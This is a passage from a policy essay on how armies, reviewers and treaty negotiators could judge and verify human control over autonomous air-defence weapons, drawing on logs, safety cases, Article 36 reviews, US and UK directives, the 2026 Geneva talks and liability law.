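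No published trial appears to have measured whether such a display can detect that a crew has lost control of a weapon, or whether crews with one make better decisions. The F-16 system has a good record, but the height of the ground is much easier to measure than a crew's understanding. A useful first experiment would give the same raids to crews with and without the display, include machine errors, and count how many of those errors each group caught.

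### A week of decisions

After an engagement, analysts have time to look for patterns that nobody could have noticed during it. They can check when each track appeared, what the display showed, which information the operator opened and how long the decision took. They can then find out whether the crew is making decisions under conditions where control was strong in the trials.

Suppose the trials measured how many planted errors the crew caught when given different amounts of time. The army approved the battery on the assumption that the crew would nearly always have at least 50 seconds, but a week's logs show that the crew had less time than that more often than assumed.

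| Time available | Errors caught in trials | Expected share of decisions | Share in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 seconds | 19 of 20 | 90% | 60% |
| 15 to 49 seconds | 12 of 20 | 8% | 25% |
| Less than 15 seconds | 3 of 20 | 2% | 15% |

If the machine makes errors equally often in each row, the crew should catch about 91% of them under the expected conditions but only 74% under the conditions recorded in the logs. The army would learn this even if the battery made no errors that week. It could then order fewer calls to headquarters, add a second crew or forbid automatic fire. The percentages are rough because each row has only twenty trials, but the crew's working conditions changed enough to justify further investigation.

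While the machine is right, an army cannot tell from logs alone whether the crew is using judgement or acting by reflex. Airports address a similar problem with X-ray machines that sometimes add the image of a gun or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag, record whether the screener notices, and then reveal that the image was artificial. An army could similarly insert artificial tracks into the battery's display. But the crew might dismiss a real missile as another test, or launch an interceptor at nothing, as a Patriot battery did in 2003. The army would therefore have to disable the launchers during the check, which it could do only while another battery was covering the area.

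Logs can also leave out the worst cases. A munition that hits its target destroys any data it has not transmitted, and an enemy who jams its link stops the transmission. Analysts may then have complete records from missions without interference but very few from missions under electronic attack.

Even complete records don't help if nobody examines them. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona while its operator was looking at a phone. The car had a camera facing the operator, and the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber could have used such recordings to check its operators' behaviour afterwards but had rarely done so.

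Reviewers also tend to judge a decision by its result. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people rated the same medical decision as better when the patient survived than when the patient died. A battery commander might praise a crew for destroying a missile they had never identified. To reduce this bias, the army could show reviewers the recording only up to the moment of decision and ask what they would have done.

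### Near misses

In 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when it was safe to descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

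Boardman and McNeish want armed forces to have ways to report loss of human control, misuse and concerns about an AI system's performance. In the life cycle they take from NATO's HFM-330 research group, this reporting is part of the post-mission debrief, which is supposed to examine how people used the technology as well as how it performed. They doubt that reviewing one system at a time will be enough. If two batteries each assume the other has checked a shared track, there may be no obvious mistake in either battery's log, so somebody has to compare the two.

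Military crews have reasons not to report a loss of control. A report could harm someone's career, or lead headquarters to forbid the automatic mode that the crew relies on for its own protection. Secrecy may also prevent a report from reaching another unit or an allied army with the same weapon. Protecting crews from punishment would help, although an army could hardly extend that protection to deliberate misconduct.

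Other near misses go unreported because the people involved don't know about them. A crew that approved a shot by reflex and happened to be right has no reason to think anything went wrong. The number of reports is also a poor measure of safety, since a rise may mean that crews have started to trust the reporting system.

### Renewing the approval

Some changes in control happen too slowly to notice in a week's logs. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, draws on research into automated cars to describe two ways control can change over time. Designers and regulators can change a system deliberately, and control can also change as drivers gain experience or as software learns and alters its own behaviour. He presents both as ways to improve control. But experience can also make people complacent, and nobody decided on the drift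 that Snook found over northern Iraq. An army that reviews a weapon only after official changes would miss both complacency and drift.

Boardman and McNeish argue that feedback has to continue throughout a system's life, especially after engineers retrain a model or the armed forces use it somewhere new. AutoPractices, a toolkit for strengthening human agency in military AI, also ends its nine stages with reviewing, reusing or retiring the system.

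The most detailed procedure for such reviews is TNO's socio-technological feedback loop, which Elands and colleagues describe as four nested loops. The governance loop produces laws and principles, the design loop applies them to a system, the configuration loop sets the system's limits, and the operation loop covers its use. Each larger loop restricts the smaller ones, and experience from operations can prompt a return to any of the loops.

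The review team has the authority to make decisions and includes lawyers, legislators, ethicists, military users, engineers and campaign groups. It assesses how one system could cause unintended harm in one context, and agrees on the goals and values that apply. It may turn these into a "harm model", a set of rules or a mathematical representation that the machine can follow. After testing, for instance in simulation, the team decides whether people have meaningful control. If they do, the armed forces can use the system, which periodic checks send through the process again.

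This would make an army state its assumptions and revisit them, which a permanent certificate does not do. But the loop still provides no way to measure control. Elands and colleagues want testing to show that unintended harm stays below an acceptable level, and a fully automatic weapon could pass that test with nobody controlling it. They also acknowledge that no institution exists to judge whether the team represents everyone it should, and call the method "still heavily under research". Such a team could meet once a year, but hardly during a battle, so the crew and its commanders would have to notice urgent changes themselves.

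A safety case is another way to keep an approval up to date. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. British armed forces have used safety cases for many years, with mixed results. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing 14 people. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared its safety case had missed the fire hazard and had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the type had flown successfully for 30 years.

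UL 4600, an American safety standard for self-driving vehicles, is meant to prevent this by linking claims in the safety case to measurements from the field. The battery's safety case might include the claim that its crew judges at least 95% of tracks within 12 seconds. If the logs show that the crew now takes longer for a fifth of the tracks, the claim is false, and the army has to retrain the crew or reduce the number of tracks it may handle.

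Assumptions like this one are much quicker to check than the final result. Every drill and engagement produces a measurement of the crew's speed, but if the machine makes one error in 200 tracks, the crew would have to judge about 11,800 tracks to face 59 errors. Monitoring therefore mainly adds evidence that a certificate's assumptions still hold. That evidence has an effect only if somebody is able and willing to restrict the weapon, and nobody restricted Patriot when the Army's tests kept revealing problems with it.

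### Before the first shot

Monitoring can't ensure that a weapon's first use is safe. When the battery arrives on the coast, there are no local logs. If it shoots down an airliner on its first night, the recordings will help investigators and may help protect later flights. A live monitor may prevent the shot, but only if its designers expected that type of error and the battery has a safe alternative to firing.

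An army can collect some of the evidence earlier by operating the weapon in its new location without letting it fire. NATO STO's *Meaningful Human Control in Information Warfare*, a symposium summary, mentions repeated testing in operational environments as one of the approaches discussed. The battery could track real airliners with its launchers disabled while analysts record every aircraft it would have attacked. If 300 airliners pass each day, it would track 9,000 in a month. By the rule of three, a month without errors would support an error rate below one in 3,000. The 60,000 passes needed to show that the battery does better than Patriot did in 2003 would take 200 days.

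The same airliners fly the route every day, so the flights provide less information than the same number of different flights would. The crew would also know that it could not fire, and no enemy would be jamming its radar or sending decoys.

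## Who must judge control, and when, under law and military policy?

The coastal battery has produced a good deal of evidence during a month of tracking airliners with its launchers disabled, and somebody must now decide whether it may fire automatically. International law divides that decision between states, which must judge a weapon before they adopt it, and commanders, who must judge each attack in which they use it. Neither duty is expressly about human control, but commanders cannot carry out theirs without control over the weapon.

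### One judgement before adoption, others in each attack

Legal review is a state's assessment of whether international law would forbid a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, requires each party to conduct a review whenever it studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. More than 170 states have joined the protocol. The United States and Türkiye have not, although American forces review weapons under their own policy. Researchers have found formal review procedures in only a small minority of the parties, and no party has to publish its findings.

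Reviewers assess a weapon as the armed force expects to use it, and according to the Red Cross committee's commentary on the protocol, a state can't foresee every misuse. If the army expects to use the coastal battery only against ballistic missiles, its reviewers could find the battery lawful without considering airliners. Because the rule covers weapons that would be unlawful in only some circumstances, the reviewers could also attach a condition, such as a ban on automatic fire beneath an open air route. Someone would then have to make sure the condition reached the commander on the coast, perhaps years later.

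Article 57 of the same treaty covers precautions in attack. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. They may not launch an attack if they expect civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. If it becomes apparent that the target is civilian, the attack must stop. For the battery, these duties fall on different people at different times.

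| Who judges | When | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing lawyers | Before the army adopts the battery | Would its expected use be unlawful in some or all circumstances? |
| The commander of the defence | Before switching to automatic fire | Have we done everything feasible to avoid hitting airliners? |
| Whoever can stop the shot | During the engagement | Has it become apparent that the target is civilian? |
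| Investigators or a court | Afterwards | Did these people act reasonably on what they knew? |

The weapon's design affects what the law requires of the crew. When the UK ratified the protocol in 1998, it stated its understanding that the duty to cancel an attack binds only people with the authority and practical possibility to do so. If the battery has a working stop command, the officer at the console must use it once a track turns out to be an airliner. If the army buys a version without one, then on the British reading nobody has that duty after launch, and the commander's precautions beforehand must compensate for the missing command. Reviewers can check for a stop command before the purchase and could object if there is none.

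What counts as one attack also matters. A commander who switches the battery to automatic for ten minutes can check the air traffic first. But if a whole week in automatic mode counts as one attack, a check on Monday might appear to satisfy the duty for a shot on Friday. The duty to stop would still apply during the week, but only if somebody was watching.

### Control as a question for the reviewers

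*Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), by Article 36, a campaign group named after the review rule, proposed that reviewers should examine human control too. Some governments at the Geneva talks wanted a new legal duty to keep weapons under human control, while others thought national reviews under existing law would be enough. The group wanted both the new duty and the reviews. It argued that reviewers apply the law as it stands, so they have no specific basis for demanding human control unless a rule requires it. This may overstate the gap, since reviewers could already reject a weapon that nobody could use with the precautions in Article 57. A new duty would still help, because reviewers in different countries could no longer decide for themselves whether control was part of their job.

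The proposal divides human control into four areas:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the intended result, the technology and the context;
- human judgement and action in time, with a chance to intervene;
- accountability to a certain standard.

The most concrete questions concern target profiles, the sensor data that a weapon treats as indicating a target. Reviewers would ask which military objects fit the profile, what else fits it, and how well tests have measured the match in different surroundings. The profile in the coastal battery's orders would do badly on the second question, because it also fits an airliner with a broken transponder.

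Reviewers would ask whether a commander can confine the weapon to an area small enough that the commander can work out what each use of force there would mean. They would also ask whether events could make an attack pointless, undesirable or illegal before the weapon strikes. Finally, they would examine how many times the weapon may use force after activation, what it reports back, and whether the commander can turn it off or change its settings.

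The answers affect one another. A weapon with a broad target profile might need tighter limits on area and time than one with a narrow profile. Reviewers might therefore let the battery fire automatically at ballistic missiles for hours, but at unidentified aircraft for only a few minutes and only in closed airspace.

Article 36 acknowledges that its questions do not mark the point where control becomes insufficient. Two honest reviewers could agree on every answer and still disagree about whether control is sufficient. But they would have to write their answers down, so a later reviewer could find out which assumption had failed.

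The group wanted an approved weapon to be reviewed again when a force changes its software or combines existing components in a new way. For example, a drone under direct human control would need another review if engineers connected it to a separate computer that chose its targets. Machine learning makes this harder because it can change how the weapon classifies objects without anyone replacing a part. A battery with four software updates a year would need four reviews a year unless somebody decided which updates mattered.

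Reviewers would consider the command structure and procedures as well as the machine, since some parts of control lie outside the technology. The group thought that some technology might never allow enough control, whatever the command structure and procedures. The proposal therefore allows reviewers to reject a technology for every context of use, but doesn't offer approval on the same basis.

A note for a SIPRI event, published in 2026 by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, places legal reviews, assurance and the specification of human-machine interaction in the procurement phase. That is a good time to demand a better display, because the buyer has not yet paid. But the orders for the coast may not exist yet, so reviewers would have to judge the battery against hypothetical orders.

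### The American and British standards

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which also contains the testing rules, requires designers to make sure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. People who authorise or operate the weapons must also do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. The first requirement concerns the capacity for control, and the second concerns conduct. Neither is enough on its own, because a weapon can allow judgement that nobody exercises, and a careful operator with a poor display may still have little control.

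Most new autonomous weapons need senior approval twice. Before formal development, the Pentagon's head of policy, its head of research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Before fielding, the head of acquisition replaces the head of research and engineering among the approvers. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this process when there is an urgent military need, but cannot waive the legal review. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision of the policy added a full-page flowchart of go/no-go decisions. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that the revision also set up a working group to support the senior reviews.

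Some weapons are exempt from the senior approvals, including operator-supervised systems that defend crewed bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if they target equipment rather than people. A battery that guards a base against missiles would probably qualify. The exemption is understandable, because armed forces have used such systems for decades and senior officials have limited time. But long use is a doubtful reason for less scrutiny, because the accidents with Aegis and Patriot involved the same broad class of weapon.

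Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version of the directive made clear what an "appropriate level" is or who determines it. For a weapon that goes through senior review, the approving officials in effect determine that level before fielding. The objection is harder to answer for exempt weapons and for later changes of use. For example, the directive does not specify how many seconds per track are appropriate when headquarters sends an approved battery to a new coast.

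The American working paper of 2018 defended the word "appropriate" as deliberately flexible, because no single level of judgement suits every weapon, or even every function of one weapon. An officer who approves a strike on a building needs different information from one who switches on a ship's last defence against missiles. That is a good reason not to set one number for all weapons in a directive, but it doesn't justify leaving the number out of the approval for a particular weapon.

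The UK's policy statement of June 2022, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can be real-time supervision or control through limits that people set in advance. Unlike the American wording, which concerns design, the British wording covers what people do as well as what the machine allows. But "involvement" is a weaker word than "control", because an operator who approves every recommendation by reflex would still count as involved.

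In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the UK government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, and the government declined. Since 2024 a separate defence directive on dependable AI has made named senior officers responsible for overseeing AI in their parts of the organisation. The UK must also review its new weapons because it is a party to the protocol, and military lawyers carry out these reviews. UK policy therefore divides the decision among several people, as American policy does, and does not specify how much human involvement is enough.

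The American wording may change. The White House had ordered a revised directive, but the government had not published it by late September 2026, so the 2023 text remained the latest public version. The Arms Control Association reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. The bill would also require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility". A defence secretary would find a law harder to loosen than a directive, but the law would be no clearer about which levels are appropriate.

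### What survived the drafting in Geneva

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that decide by consensus. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) worked from 2024 to 2026 on a set of elements for a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapon systems. The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, after the text had changed considerably.

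An early version, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It would have limited the types of targets, the duration and area of use, and the number of engagements. According to Varella in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, the United States rejected the term "human control" at the March session and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". This wording would have required people to act honestly and carefully, without requiring that they be able to change the outcome.

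The July 2026 draft still contained much that would help an examiner. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC welcomed the draft's four specific measures on human judgement and control, and its call for testing in realistic and variable environments. The draft also required weapons to identify, select and engage targets predictably and reliably, and prohibited the use of weapons whose effects people could not anticipate and limit as the law requires.

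However, the July draft no longer included a provision that would have restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. The Red Cross committee wanted it restored to prevent attacks on, for example, a civilian bus that has carried soldiers but is carrying civilians again when the weapon strikes. The committee also asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

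On 3 September the chair also removed the paragraph on manufacture and related matters. Under December's version, states were not to make, acquire or transfer weapons that nobody could use lawfully, except for training and countermeasures. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. Deleting the paragraph avoided both problems but also removed a rule that would have given a failed review consequences before anyone used the weapon. Switzerland called the remaining text a minimum basis for moving forward and warned against further cuts.

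More cuts followed the next day. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, relays the Washington Post's account, which drew on documents and three people with knowledge of the talks. American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards deleted, including:

- the requirement that systems operate predictably and reliably;
- the requirement to consider ethics when using AI weapons;
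- human review, before a strike, of targets that an AI system had identified.

The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. The chair had acknowledged that several delegations did not regard the terms in the paragraph on systems' operation as agreed terms of international law. But the deletions mattered for verification, because an outside examiner can at least test a weapon for reliability and check whether a procedure for reviewing targets exists.

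The adopted report describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, points out that this could cover a changing network of sensors and software. States might then have to review programs that help to select targets but are not weapons themselves. Reviewers also could not always predict which components would operate together, so they might not know exactly what they were reviewing.

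The chair explained on the last day that whether a system fits the description depends on its capability, whatever its designers intended. A system fits if it chooses its own targets within a class of objects. This differs from attacking a group of targets that the attackers have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. On that reading, the coastal battery would count when it fires at any unidentified aircraft, but homing missiles aimed at one particular line of tanks might not.

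A few hours before the group adopted its report, Türkiye stated how it interpreted the text, which still referred to control, human judgement and legal reviews. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye held that control and human judgement set no new legal standard and did not mean constant direct control. It also held that each state would conduct legal reviews under its own obligations and that nobody would have to share source code or training data. The statement does not bind other delegations, but it shows how a government could accept the words "human control" without accepting any outside check.

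Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the adopted text did not reflect all the progress in the talks but was enough to start negotiating. The treaty's parties met for that purpose at its Seventh Review Conference in November. According to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), nearly 100 countries favoured negotiating a binding ban on weapons that can kill without a human giving the final order.

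Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that at about two in the morning of 21 November, the final night, the draft mandate was still to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases, and by half past three both were gone. States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left open whether it would be binding. Switzerland's foreign ministry called this a significant step forward, while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it disappointing. Both descriptions are defensible, since the states agreed to start drafting but gave every participant a veto over the result. Until they finish, each government will keep deciding for itself how much control is enough.

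### Can outsiders check a standard that depends on context?

People who favour judgement in context argue that a fixed standard would fit no real operation. Suppose a treaty required 30 seconds of human deliberation before each shot. The coastal battery's practised crew can judge a single track in 12 seconds, so the rule would sometimes forbid a shot that the crew had judged properly. It would also permit a shot by an operator who had waited two minutes without considering it. Changing the required time would change which shots were wrongly forbidden or permitted, but wouldn't eliminate these errors.

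Critics reply that if only the user can decide what was appropriate, nobody else can show that the user was wrong. A government could call almost any arrangement appropriate to its context. It could also keep secret the facts that might prove otherwise, as the UK does with its rules of engagement.

A standard can depend on context and still let others judge whether the user met it. Courts decide whether doctors and drivers took reasonable care, although no rule covers every patient or road. International judges have done the same with attacks in war. In 2003 a United Nations tribunal convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić over the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo. To judge whether an attack was disproportionate, it asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances would have expected.

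The tribunal could apply that test because it had witnesses, documents and years to examine them. Outsiders judging human control of a weapon would need equivalent evidence, such as its logs, its settings and the crew's orders. They would also need a benchmark. If the logs show that the battery's crew spent 15 seconds on each track, an investigator can't tell whether that was enough unless somebody has measured how well such crews perform in 15 seconds. The critics are therefore right to object to a standard that is both undefined and secret, but publishing one fixed number for all weapons would not solve the problem.

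Secrecy can be legitimate as well as convenient, since an enemy could exploit a published limit on the crew's workload. Governments could keep such limits secret and still publish who reviews their weapons, which questions the reviewers ask and how often they refuse approval. In civil aviation, the UN's agency ICAO audits how well national authorities oversee safety and publishes scores for them, without inspecting every airliner itself. An equivalent body for weapon reviews could check whether a country's reviewers are competent and independent of the people who want the weapon, but not whether a particular crew had control.

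Inspecting the weapons themselves would be harder. A state cannot rebuild destroyed chemical weapons as soon as inspectors leave, but it could change a weapon system's software within minutes. Inspectors could test the stop command on a range without seeing any source code, but they would have to trust that the army kept the same software version in the field.

In a 2013 working paper for the robot arms control committee ICRAC, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armed forces keep sealed electronic records of each engagement, including the human decision to attack. A state would disclose only a short code computed from each record. If a suspicious attack led to an inquiry, investigators could recompute the code from the full record to check whether anyone had altered it. The state would find it hard to invent a careful decision afterwards, but could keep its other records secret.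 However, the record would show only that an operator had pressed a key, not what the operator understood, and a state that refused an inquiry would reveal nothing.

Domestic bodies may have better access. A 2024 law requires the Pentagon to report to Congress on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Legislators can demand classified documents and withhold money, which no foreign inspector can do. But they are mainly concerned with their own country's forces, and people abroad whom those forces' weapons could hit cannot vote for them.

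### A certificate as evidence and as an excuse

According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation at the Geneva talks defended human control as necessary for deciding who is legally responsible if an autonomous weapon breaks the law. A certificate might help settle responsibility, depending on what it states. Suppose the coastal battery fires automatically beneath an open air route and hits an airliner. If its certificate allows automatic fire only at ballistic missiles in closed airspace, the commander who ignored that limit cannot easily claim not to have known about it. But if the certificate only describes the battery as suitable for air defence, the commander can cite it as proof of reasonable care.

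A precise certificate also makes it easier to hold its issuers to account. If the battery hits an airliner although the crew has observed every limit, investigators will ask who approved those limits and on what evidence. Charles Haddon-Cave's review of the Nimrod explosion over Afghanistan was able to criticise ten people by name, partly because the work on the safety case could be traced through documents and meetings. But each extra signatory gives the others someone else to blame. The lawyer may have relied on the testers, the testers on the manufacturer, and the commander on all of them.

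No certificate removes the state's responsibility, because under Additional Protocol I a party answers for everything its armed forces do. But most war crimes require intent or knowledge, so a commander who honestly relied on a certificate and hit an airliner by mistake would probably not be guilty of one, though the same might be true without the certificate. Command responsibility would not make the commander guilty either, because it concerns crimes by subordinates and a battery cannot commit a crime. Military discipline can also punish carelessness, as the blame that fell on the captain of the Gettysburg suggests.

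The crew risks taking most of the blame. In the F/A-18 case of 2003, an Army board recommended a reprimand for an officer whose order had unexpectedly caused a Patriot launch. A certificate showing that the crew was qualified could strengthen the case against such an officer. If it also recorded that nobody had tested automatic mode with launchers on standby, investigators would have reason to examine the commanders who chose that combination.

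Manufacturers have more protection, at least in the United States. In 1988 the Supreme Court decided a case about a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned in a crash, allegedly because the escape hatch opened outwards against the water. It held that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if three conditions are met:

- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to them;
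- the supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

A detailed government certificate could therefore help a weapons maker meet the first condition. But a company would still fail the third if it hid a fault, as Boeing hid a change to the 737 MAX from the officials who set pilots' training.

American law also bars claims against the government and its contractors that arise from the military's combatant activities. Relatives of people who died on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the US government and companies that had helped to build Aegis, but in 1992 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case on that ground. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million of public money to the Iranian victims' families in a settlement with Iran. No court examined whether a better display might have saved the airliner.

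Mary Cummings proposes ending weapons manufacturers' indemnity, which is the government's promise to pay if a company loses a claim. This would change little if these barriers led courts to dismiss the claims first, so lawmakers would also have to narrow the legal defences.

Suppose a maker could repair an identification fault for $1 million, and the fault has a 1% chance of causing an accident that would lead to $200 million in claims. The expected cost of the claims is $2 million, so a maker that had to pay them would save money by repairing the fault. If the government promises to pay, the maker saves money by doing nothing, unless it fears losing future orders. But even if the maker were liable, the repair would cost more than the expected claims if claimants could trace only one in five such accidents to the maker's fault, because the expected cost would then fall to $400,000. Liability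 would have the effect Cummings wants only if courts could see logs and test records.

Companies that faced these costs might raise their prices or refuse to supply a weapon. They might also insist on narrow conditions of use, such as a ban on automatic fire beneath air routes, to avoid paying for a commander's risky decision. The army could accept those limits or agree in writing to take on the extra risk itself.
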